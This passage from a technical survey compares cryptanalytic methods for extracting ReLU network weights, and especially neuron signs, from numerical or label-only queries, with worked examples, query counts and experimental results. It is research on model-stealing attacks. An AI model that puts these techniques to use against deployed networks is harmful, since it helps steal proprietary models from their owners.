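| 3 | 1,275 | 3,468 s | 68% | 55% |
| 4 | 876 | 2,311 s | 3% | 53% |

The figures for the second and third layers fit the simple estimate of 55%. The two teams disagree about the first layer. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues found that every vote there was correct, because the attacker can move the target neuron while holding the others still. Tang and colleagues also found that every first-layer vote was correct in a smaller CIFAR-10 network, so their 54% probably comes from walking in a different direction.

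Few dual points gave a vote in the fourth layer because the walks kept hitting bends caused by neurons the attacker already knew, more than twelve per dual point on average. The attacker needs a new normal at each of these bends and gives up on the dual point if the walk doesn't get past them.

The often-quoted running time of about 8.5 hours on 256 cores is an estimate. The team timed individual neurons on four cores each and assumed that the server would process 64 at a time. They left out the time for finding dual points and measuring the normals beside them, which they had done beforehand, and they assumed that the attacker had recovered all earlier layers perfectly. Signature recovery took about 16 more hours on a similar machine. That figure excludes the time needed to sort the dual points by neuron, which would have been weeks without further optimisation.

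The 2025 paper describes this as extracting nearly a million parameters, but calls it a proof of concept and leaves a complete attack from labels alone to future work. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, explain why the remaining step is hard. The test program read the bends and normals exactly from the network's internal values, but a real attacker has to measure them. A slightly wrong normal makes the walk drift off the boundary, and this drift looks like a bend. Large steps may jump over a neuron's boundary, while small steps use up queries. Just after a bend, the old flat piece is still so close that the new normal is hard to measure.

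### Comparing directions instead of distances

In September 2026, Tang and colleagues published Normal Alignment, which uses only the two normals at a dual point and so needs no walking. The attacker has usually measured these normals already for the signature step.

On the inactive side, the normal is a combination of the weight vectors of the other active neurons. The normal on the active side also includes the target's weight vector, multiplied by its output coefficient, which usually makes the normal longer. In the example, the active-side normal (4, 3) has length 5, while the inactive-side normal (1, 3) has length about 3.16.

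The attacker can't learn these lengths from labels, but can tell which normal is longer from their directions. The two normals differ only along the target's weight vector, here (1, 0), so their perpendicular parts are equal. The normal closer to the line of the weight vector is therefore longer. The attacker calculates the cosine of the angle between each normal and (1, 0), which is 0.8 on the right and 0.32 on the left, and votes for the right-hand side as active. Reversing the recovered weights changes the sign of both cosines but not their sizes, so the attacker doesn't need to know the neuron's sign to compare them.

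The vote can be wrong. If the first neuron entered D with weight −1 instead of 3, the right-hand normal would be (0, 3), its cosine would be zero, and the attacker would wrongly choose the left-hand side.

The same error affects the neuron wiggle. Along the target's weight vector, the two normals have components N and S + N, where S is the target's signal and N is the noise from the other neurons. Normal Alignment, which uses only labels, votes correctly if |S + N| > |N|. The wiggle votes correctly under the same condition when the network's only output is the numerical value of D.

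The success rates agree as well. Tang and colleagues assume random, normally distributed output coefficients and derive a formula for the chance of a correct vote. Written in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio r, it becomes

1 − arctan(2/r) / π,

as in the simple model of the wiggle. In four CIFAR-10 networks with three hidden layers, the formula predicted that 66% of the votes would be right, and 70% were. As with the wiggle, neurons with similar weight vectors make wrong votes more likely. In deeper layers, the attacker can compare only the parts of the vectors that lie in the directions they can reach.

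Tang and colleagues compared the two methods on a 192-64^(8)-10 network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 64-96^(3)-32-10 network trained on handwritten digits, both with images reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. From the second layer of the CIFAR-10 network onwards, 68% to 71% of the Normal Alignment votes were right, compared with 53% to 57% for Future Toggle. On the digit network, Normal Alignment averaged 69% over all layers and Future Toggle averaged 61%.

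| Network | Future Toggle, 1,000 dual points per neuron | Normal Alignment, 200 | Normal Alignment with SOE, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192-64^(8)-10 | 470 of 512 signs | 495 of 512 | 512 of 512 |
| 64-96^(3)-32-10 | 277 of 320 signs | 307 of 320 | 320 of 320 |

Normal Alignment's errors also have lower confidence levels. In the digit network's last hidden layer, only about 0.2% of the dual points produced a Future Toggle vote. One neuron got just two votes, both wrong, so its confidence level was 1.

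### SOE without numerical outputs

Votes alone still leave errors, so Tang and colleagues combine them with a label-only version of SOE, which Canales-Martínez and Santos had presented at LATINCRYPT 2025. The idea is to take small steps that stay on a flat piece of the decision boundary. Since D is zero before and after each step, the attacker knows its change without measuring it. With y for the changes in the target layer's recovered values and c for the unknown coefficients, every step gives

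c · y = 0.

Suppose the attacker in the example has recovered p = 1 − x₁, with the wrong sign, and q = x₁ + 3x₂, with the right one. At (0.7, 1.1), a step of (0.3, −0.1) stays on the boundary. It lowers p by 0.3 and leaves q unchanged, so −0.3c₁ = 0 and the first neuron is inactive. An inactive neuron should have a negative input, but p is 0.3, so the attacker reverses its sign. The second neuron must be active, because otherwise nothing would influence D. Its input should be positive, and q is 4, so the attacker keeps its sign.

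The equations don't determine the overall scale of c, but the attacker only needs to know which entries are zero, so d − 1 independent equations are enough for a layer of d neurons. The layer still needs d degrees of freedom, as in the raw-output version, because one direction always leads off the boundary.

In deep layers, the attacker follows Liu and colleagues in using confident votes and equations from other regions to make up for missing equations. To find these regions, the attacker walks along the boundary between the same two classes, passes through bends caused by earlier layers, and stops at any other bend. The normals may have different lengths in different regions, but this doesn't affect the solutions because the right side of every equation is zero.

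The combination recovered every sign in both networks, in about 28 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 39 minutes for the digits, not counting the search for dual points. Combining SOE with Future Toggle took over three hours for CIFAR-10 and recovered 469 of 512 signs, and an attacker would have needed up to 2^52 guesses to fix the rest. For the digits, it took about 48 hours and recovered 296 of 320 signs, and fixing the rest would have needed up to 2^82 guesses.

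On the digit network, Tang and colleagues measured the normals with about 440 million label queries. On the CIFAR-10 network, they computed the normals from the weights and estimated that an attacker would need about 2.3 billion queries. In both cases they supplied the signatures and all earlier layers.

On the architecture from 2025, with exact normals, Normal Alignment got 830 of the 832 signs right and the combination got all 832, in 1 hour and 43 minutes on eight cores.

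As in the raw-output setting, the combination fails if it removes an active neuron. The combination relied on votes with confidence levels as low as 0.60. If each of a neuron's 200 votes were equally likely to be right or wrong, the neuron would reach that level less than 1% of the time, but some neurons' votes consistently favor the wrong sign. In the sixth layer of the CIFAR-10 network, one wrong sign had a confidence level of 0.64, equal to the lowest level the combination relied on in that layer.

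### The cosine and projection tests

Ito and colleagues developed a similar method in the same month. Their cosine test also compares the angles that the two normals make with the target's weight vector. Over many dual points, the cosine varies more widely on the active side, where the normal contains the target's weights with a coefficient that may be positive or negative. The attacker squares both cosines, subtracts one from the other and averages the differences. This average gives more weight to the clear cases than Normal Alignment does, which counts each comparison as one vote.

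A direct comparison in the network's input space soon stops working in deeper layers, because earlier layers stretch some directions and shrink others. Ito and colleagues therefore first translate the normals into the target layer's input space, as Tang and colleagues do.

In a trained network, many neurons in a layer have similar weight vectors, so even the inactive side's normal may point along the target neuron's weight vector. To correct for this, Ito and colleagues then rescale the space so that directions shared by many of the other neurons count for less. Each neuron contributes the product of its weight vector with itself to the rescaling. This product is the same for w and −w, so the attacker can rescale the space before knowing any signs in the layer.

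For a layer of width d with about half the neurons active and d/2 degrees of freedom, they estimate the cosine's variance as 2/d on the inactive side and 6/d on the active side. About 45 dual points should then be enough to make the average difference three times its standard error.

One experiment used 50 dual points per neuron on a 784-128^(5)-10 digit classifier, with exact signatures, normals and earlier layers supplied. In layers two to five, the cosine test got 506 of 510 signs right. Future Toggle got 337 right from the same points, although it normally uses many more.

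The projection test can correct the remaining errors because the inactive side's normal is a combination of only the other active neurons' weight vectors. In the example, the only other neuron has weights (1, 3). The left-hand normal is a multiple of this vector and the right-hand one is not, so the left-hand side is inactive. A single dual point is enough to determine the sign, and the answer would be the same if the first neuron entered D with weight −1, the case in which comparing angles fails.

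The test works only if the other neurons' weight vectors don't span all the reachable directions, because otherwise any normal would be a combination of them. In the first layer of the digit classifier, the 127 other neurons can't span 784 dimensions, so the test works for every neuron. In deeper layers it usually fails at first. The attacker starts with the neurons whose signs the cosine test has settled most clearly, works out which of them are inactive at a given dual point, and removes their weight vectors. Once few enough vectors remain, the test works. If the attacker removes a neuron by mistake, they can usually tell, because neither normal will then fit.

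Ito and colleagues verified or corrected every sign of the digit classifier this way. The projection test almost never fails with exact numbers, but rounding and measurement errors make it harder to tell a normal that fits from one that doesn't.

### An attack from labels alone

Because those errors are unavoidable in an end-to-end extraction, Ito and colleagues assign the clearest signs first and use each one to improve the estimates for the others. They then check the whole layer against the normals they have already collected and correct the signs that don't fit. In most cases the sign step needs no extra queries.

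Ito and colleagues extracted networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They collected 400,000 dual points for each six-layer network. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active, and each copy gave the same label as the original on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. They describe this as the first extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone.

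They measured agreement on inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Such inputs look like noise, so the copies could agree more or less often on pictures. The measure is also less strict than the error bounds in the raw-output setting, since two networks can give the same label with quite different scores. (Labels could never determine the scores completely, because adding the same amount to every score changes no label.)

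With 16 neurons per layer, these networks are narrow enough for an exhaustive search. The extraction shows that the new sign step works despite real measurement errors through six layers. For wider layers, the evidence still comes from tests with supplied signatures.

### Neurons that almost never switch

At CRYPTO 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo questioned whether hard-label extraction takes polynomial time as networks get deeper. In Tang and colleagues' summary of the argument, the attacker must observe each neuron switching, which can become exponentially difficult for neurons that are nearly always active. Future Toggle, Normal Alignment and the cosine and projection tests also depend on observing the switch, because they start from the target neuron's dual points. Label-only SOE can start from other points on the decision boundary, but it needs the neuron's signature, which the attacker also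 gets from dual points.

Such neurons can occur in any layer after the first, where every input is the output of a ReLU and therefore never negative. If h₁ and h₂ are two such inputs, a neuron with the value h₁ + h₂ + 1 is always active and has no dual points. If only one in a million random searches finds a dual point for a neuron, the attacker needs about a million searches to find each one. The number of queries stays polynomial only if the fraction of searches that succeed doesn't shrink exponentially with depth.

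Their alternative, cross-layer extraction, recovers the missing weights from the next layer. Suppose that a next-layer neuron has the value

3·ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + 1) + ReLU(h₁ − h₂) − 8.

Since the first ReLU never blocks anything, this equals

3h₁ + 3h₂ + ReLU(h₁ − h₂) − 5.

The boundary of the next-layer neuron therefore reveals the always-active neuron's weights multiplied by 3. Because the always-active neuron never switches, the attacker can treat it as a linear function and doesn't have to find which side it is active on.

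Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues have since added an end-to-end demonstration from labels alone to their paper. According to Ito and colleagues, the target network has specially constructed weights, which makes the signs easier to recover. The demonstration therefore gives little evidence about how often neurons switch in trained networks. Tang and colleagues mention the objection but still describe their sign recovery as polynomial-time. This doesn't answer it, because they assume the attacker already has the signatures and dual points.

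The trained networks tested so far contain few neurons that are always or never active. Ito and colleagues found no always-active neurons in the networks they extracted end to end, and used cross-layer extraction only to fill in individual missing weights. In layers two to five of the 784-128^(5)-10 classifier, they excluded two of 512 neurons as always or never active. But these counts leave out neurons that switch very rarely, which can also make dual points hard to find.

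## What the attacks share, and what “polynomial time” covers

All the attacks in this table recover a network layer by layer and find its neurons by their kinks or bends. "Nothing" in the fourth column means the attacker started without any weights.

| Attack | Network returns | Largest network | Supplied in advance | Sign method | Time for signs | Total time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
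| Carlini and colleagues | numbers | 784-128-1 | nothing | Freeze, otherwise search | – | under 1 h | – |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | numbers | 3072-256^(8)-10 | signatures, earlier layers | SOE, wiggle, last-layer method | about 30 min (estimate) | signs only | 256 cores |
| Foerster and colleagues | numbers | 784-64^(2)-1 | earlier layers | wiggle with 15 votes | small part of the total | 98 min | – |
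| Chen and colleagues (PReLU) | numbers | 784-60-1 | nothing | weights of the next layer | no extra queries | – | one core |
| Liu and colleagues, sign test | numbers | 3072-256^(8)-10 | earlier layers | wiggle with SOE | – | signs only | – |
| Liu and colleagues, complete | numbers | 3072-8^(8)-1 | nothing | wiggle with SOE | 13 min | 19.5 h | one desktop processor |
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues | labels | 3072-256^(3)-64-10 | earlier layers, exact bends and normals | Future Toggle | about 8.5 h (estimate) | about 24.5 h, without sorting the dual points | 256 cores |
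| Tang and colleagues | labels | 3072-256^(3)-64-10 | signatures, earlier layers, exact normals | Normal Alignment with SOE | 1 h 43 min | signs only | 8 cores |
| Ito and colleagues, sign test | labels | 784-128^(5)-10 | signatures, earlier layers, exact normals | cosine and projection tests | – | signs only | – |
| Ito and colleagues, complete | labels | six hidden layers of 16 | nothing | cosine and projection tests | – | – | – |

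In every row with more than one hidden layer of 64 or more neurons, the researchers supplied signatures, earlier layers or both. The completely extracted networks with more than three hidden layers have only 8 or 16 neurons per layer. The widest hidden layer in any completely extracted network has 128 neurons, and that network has no other hidden layers.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as d³ for a layer of d neurons. A search through 2^d combinations takes exponential time. Researchers call an attack polynomial-time based on a count of operations, a measured running time or a proof.

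### A count of operations

Canales-Martínez and colleagues measure their attack's polynomial running time in operations. They assume that the network and the attacker calculate with infinite precision, that each operation takes one unit of time, and that the attacker can make arbitrarily small changes to an input.

The count also assumes a constant number of votes per neuron for the wiggle and enough degrees of freedom in the layer for SOE, though both can vary in practice.

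Chen and colleagues count queries for networks with the PReLU activation. For a layer of d_i neurons that receives d_{i−1} inputs, they collect about d_i·log₂ d_i critical points and spend 4d_{i−1} − 1 queries on each, which gives

d_i·(4d_{i−1} − 1)·log₂ d_i.

For the two hidden layers of a 196-20-20-1 network, the formula gives about 75,000 queries. The attack used about 670,000, since the formula leaves out constant factors. The formula also assumes that a random search is equally likely to hit any neuron's boundary. If one neuron switches far less often than the others, the attacker needs many more critical points to find it.

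Infinite precision is harder to justify. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect the number of bits needed to grow only polynomially, because the attack performs polynomially many operations. That argument isn't sufficient by itself, because squaring a number 50 times takes only 50 operations, but the exact result can have about 2^50 times as many digits as the original.

The measured errors are more reassuring, since Foerster and colleagues lost only about one decimal digit per layer when they skipped the refinement step. At that rate, the number of digits needed grows in proportion to the depth, which is polynomial. But a 64-bit number holds only about 16 digits, so the attacker would run out after at most 16 layers. They can calculate with more digits, but they can't make the target network return more.

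Canales-Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that their attack, like most attacks on ciphers, is heuristic and can fail in unlucky cases, such as when a neuron almost never switches. They expect such a neuron to do little harm, because the next layer's weights can absorb its nearly linear behaviour. In their trained networks, they found some neurons that were always inactive but none that were always active.

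### A measured running time

We can judge from a running time whether an attack is practical for one network, but not how the time grows with the network's size. Researchers would have to time complete extractions of wider and wider networks to measure that growth.

The deep networks extracted so far are so narrow that an exponential search over the signs would also be feasible, so the attack's running times on them can't show that it is polynomial.

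A polynomial-time attack can still be too slow to be practical. If extraction time grew with the fourth power of the network's width, an extraction that takes 19.5 hours would take about 22 years on a network ten times as wide.

### A proven bound

Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, prove a polynomial bound for networks of the form

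f(x) = u · ReLU(V·ReLU(Wx + b) + c).

They count the output layer, so their three-layer network has two hidden layers. Let d be the number of inputs, and d₁ and d₂ the widths of the hidden layers. Their algorithm reconstructs the function exactly, for every input, with a number of queries and operations that is polynomial in d, d₁, d₂ and log(1/δ). The theorem has three conditions:

- The first hidden layer is no wider than the input, so d₁ ≤ d.
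- For any non-negative outputs of the first hidden layer, a small change in any one of them changes the network's output.
- The network is δ-regular, which means that it keeps a margin of at least δ from degenerate cases, such as two neurons with the same boundary.

The margin can be tiny because only its logarithm enters the bound. Networks with no margin form a set of measure zero. If we add a random number between −2^−d and 2^−d to each weight of any such network, the margin becomes large enough for the attack to run in polynomial time with probability at least 1 − 2^−d.

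The condition on the output fails wherever all the second-layer neurons are inactive. Daniely and Granot prove that it holds for most weights if d₂ is at least 3.5 times d₁, though this ratio isn't necessary. The first two hidden layers of the 2024 CIFAR-10 network have 256 neurons each, so the result wouldn't cover them even if the output layer followed directly.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Search along one coordinate axis for kinks. In a regular network, every first-layer neuron's boundary crosses the axis exactly once.
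2. Discard the boundaries of second-layer neurons. These bend when they meet a first-layer boundary, whereas a first-layer boundary continues straight through the whole input space.
3. Find each first-layer sign by moving the input at right angles to all the other neurons' weight vectors, as in Freeze.
4. Calculate inputs that produce any desired non-negative first-layer outputs, and extract the rest as a network with one hidden layer.

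The proof therefore covers a case where Freeze already worked in 2020, but not the wiggle, which attackers need in the middle of deep networks. Daniely and Granot call two- and three-layer networks too shallow for practical use, and assume exact outputs.

### Given examples and chosen queries

A theorem from Blum and Rivest's 1988 paper, *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, may seem to rule out polynomial-time extraction. As Canales-Martínez and colleagues summarise it, even deciding whether some two-layer network with three neurons fits a given list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for this would also yield one for a large class of problems that have no known polynomial-time solution.

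But the theorem is about a fixed list of examples. Someone may have chosen them to make the task hard, and there may be no such network that fits them. An attacker knows that the network exists and can choose further queries. For example, suppose a network with one input has a single kink between 0 and 1. Given only the outputs at 0 and 1, the kink could be in many places. An attacker who can query the network can repeatedly halve the interval containing the kink, locating it to within 10^−15 after 50 halvings.

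Chosen queries don't make every network easy to extract, though. In their conference slides, Carlini and colleagues exclude worst-case networks, such as one built from a 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula.

A network that checks a password shows why such exclusions are necessary. Let the password be a string of n zeros and ones, s₁ to s_n. For each input x_i, two first-layer neurons together compute

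c_i = ReLU(x_i) − ReLU(x_i − 1),

which limits the input to the range from 0 to 1. A single second-layer neuron has the value

½ − |c₁ − s₁| − … − |c_n − s_n|.

Each absolute value is linear in c_i, because s_i is 0 or 1. The network outputs zero unless every c_i is close to the right digit, so each query tests at most one password. With 60 inputs, the network has only 121 neurons but 2^60 possible passwords, or about 10^18.

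No attack can extract all such networks exactly with polynomially many queries, so any theorem that guarantees exact extraction needs conditions that exclude them. Two of Daniely and Granot's conditions exclude this network, because its first layer has twice as many neurons as inputs and almost no change in that layer's outputs affects the network's output. However, an attacker who only wants a copy that is right on nearly all inputs in the cube can return one that always outputs zero.

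### Rival claims to be first

Several groups claim to have been first, but most of their claims are compatible because they cover different results. Daniely and Granot claim the first polynomial-time result for networks with two hidden layers, and they prove their result. Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the search over signs from the general attack, but their evidence is an operation count and a test with supplied signatures.

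Tang and colleagues credit Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues with the first polynomial-time attack that uses only the network's output labels. The evidence is again a count and a partial test. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes the count for deep networks.

Liu and colleagues' description of their attack as "the very first end-to-end model extraction method that runs in polynomial time" is too broad if taken literally. The 2020 attack already runs in polynomial time on networks where Freeze works, such as 784-128-1. Chen and colleagues also reported complete polynomial-time extractions of PReLU networks with one or two hidden layers in September 2025, five months before Liu and colleagues added their sign step.

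Liu and colleagues increased the depth at which parameters can be recovered. They write that no earlier method could efficiently recover parameters beyond the third hidden layer in any setting. They discuss one apparent exception, the fourth hidden layer of the label-only CIFAR-10 network, and explain that this layer avoids the usual loss of rank because it is much narrower than the layers before it.

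### Which assumptions create the sign problem

An attacker needs the signs partly because the copy must have the same architecture as the original. Daniely and Granot drop this requirement for networks with one hidden layer by letting the copy include an extra linear term that goes straight from the input to the output.

Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, a wrong sign changes the output only by a multiple of z. The attacker can choose every sign arbitrarily, measure the remaining difference near one input with d + 1 queries, and add it to the copy. For example, take the network

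3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 2·ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 4) + 1.

With the wrong sign for the second neuron, the attacker obtains

3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4) + 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 7,

which is the same function. At (3, 2), both expressions equal 16. This works at any width, even if the layer has far more neurons than the network has inputs.

In a deeper network, the extra term has to enter the next layer before its ReLUs. The copy would then need connections that skip a layer, and the attacker would have to recover their weights too. The attacks on deep networks assume the original has no such connections, so the attacker has to find the signs.

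The difficulty of recovering signs also depends on the activation function. For some functions, if a neuron's weights and bias are reversed, either the next layer can compensate for the change or the attacker can see it directly. The table compares ReLU with several alternatives. GELU and SiLU are smooth relatives of ReLU. HardTanh cuts values off at −1 and 1, while ELU and SELU are linear for positive values and curved for negative ones.

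| Activation σ | Effect of reversing z | Does the attacker have to find the sign? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, GELU, SiLU | σ(z) − σ(−z) = z | yes, because second differences don't show the linear term |
| leaky ReLU with negative slope α | σ(z) − σ(−z) = (1 + α)z | yes, for the same reason |
| sigmoid, step function | σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) | no, the next layer's weights and biases can absorb the change |
| HardTanh | σ(−z) = −σ(z) | no, the next layer's weights can absorb the change |
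| ELU, SELU | the curved side changes places with the straight one | yes, but the shape of the output shows it |

Later work has extended extraction to smooth functions, although Carlini and colleagues considered piecewise linearity essential. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (2026), Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues attack networks with GELU, SiLU, SELU, sigmoid and other activations that are nearly linear outside a narrow region. They use higher derivatives and compare neighbouring linear zones instead of relying on ReLU's kink. They find signatures easier to recover for several of these functions than for ReLU, and they can also identify an unknown activation function.

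Although signatures are easier to recover for GELU and SiLU, the sign problem remains because the identity in the table still holds. But in a sigmoid network, the attacker has no signs to find.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) covers leaky ReLU, PReLU, HardTanh, ELU and the step function, both with numerical outputs and with labels only. It also discusses whether mixing activation functions could make a network more secure.

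### When both sides pass something on

A leaky ReLU differs from a PReLU only in that its negative slope is fixed instead of learned. Chen and colleagues point out that the 2020 sign test does not work for these activations, because neither side of the boundary leaves the output unchanged.

The attacker can compare the sizes of the changes instead. Take the network 3·σ(z) + σ(v), with z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 and v = x₁ + x₂, where σ has slope ¼ for negative inputs. At (0, 1), z is 0 and the output is 1. A step of (⅓, −⅓) raises z by 1, keeps v constant and raises the output to 4. The opposite step lowers the output to 0.25. The changes have sizes 3 and 0.75. The larger change is on the active side, and dividing the smaller by the larger gives the slope for negative inputs.

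Chen and colleagues' method uses this comparison by solving one system of equations on each side of the critical point. This requires the layer to be no wider than the one before it. But they can't refine the slopes they obtain, and errors in the slopes spoil the recovery of deeper layers.

Their better method splits each neuron into two, one that outputs max(z, 0) and another that outputs min(z, 0). The attacker then extracts the next layer as if it had twice as many inputs. In the example, the two halves have outgoing weights of 3 and 0.75, which again give the sign and the slope. Refining the next layer's weights also refines the slopes. For a 32-16-16-1 network, the bound on the output error fell from about 0.55 to about 10^−6.

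Given the earlier layers and signatures, splitting recovered every sign in eight networks where the wiggle had made errors. The widest of these networks was 784-210-210-1.

With a slope of zero, one of the two outgoing weights would be zero, so the same comparison would also reveal a ReLU neuron's sign. However, each critical point would have to provide as many independent equations as SOE needs.

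Chen and colleagues assume that all slopes lie between 0 and 1. Without this limit, the sign of a PReLU neuron would have no fixed meaning. If σ_s is the PReLU with slope s, then

σ_s(z) = −s·σ_{1/s}(−z),

so a neuron with reversed weights, slope 1/s and a rescaled outgoing weight does the same job. A ReLU has no such equivalent because its slope is zero.

Leakage helps the attacker because no neuron blocks a direction completely. But it also means every neuron in the previous layer adds an unknown to the signature equations, whereas about half drop out with ReLU. Chen and colleagues' attack therefore fails if a hidden layer is wider than an earlier layer. The ReLU version can handle some widening, but Chen and colleagues found that the 2020 code failed on a 10-30-30-1 network.

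Leaky ReLUs can also reveal neurons that would have no critical points with ReLU. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) gives the example of a second-layer neuron with the pre-activation value σ(x) + 1. This value is never below 1 with ReLU, so the neuron is always active, but with a leaky ReLU of slope α the neuron switches at x = −1/α.

Chen and colleagues also ran their attack on class probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between two raw scores, so the attacker can use it as a numerical output. The attack usually worked even when the network returned only its few highest probabilities. On a 20-10-10 network that returned only the top two, it failed because the attacker could no longer reach some critical points.

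### Fewer digits

Foerster and colleagues found that the wiggle tolerates rounding in the attacker's recovered weights. Low precision in the target's outputs is a bigger problem.

The two-neuron network above outputs 16 at (3, 2). Just above 16, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 1/64 apart. A step along x₁ changes the output by six times the step's length, so measuring this change to within 1% requires a step of about 0.26. With 64-bit numbers, a step of about 10^−13 is enough. A step of 0.26 does no harm in a network with two neurons, but it may switch several neurons on or off in a network with thousands.

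Abad and colleagues compared signature recovery from networks that compute in 64, 32 and 16 bits. They also tried the longest possible steps to reduce the effect of rounding. This helps only if the attacker can tell whether a step stays within one linear region. At low precision, their test for this sometimes accepted steps that crossed a boundary, and the longer steps then made the recovered signatures less accurate.

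Their experiments don't include sign recovery, but the sign methods should differ in how much rounding they tolerate. SOE has to distinguish a true zero from a small coefficient, so even modest rounding can cause errors. A wiggle vote depends only on which of two changes is larger, so rounding can flip it only when the two are nearly equal.

The network calculates labels from rounded scores, even though the labels themselves have no digits to round. When two scores differ by less than the rounding error, either label can appear, so the attacker can locate the decision boundary only to within that error.
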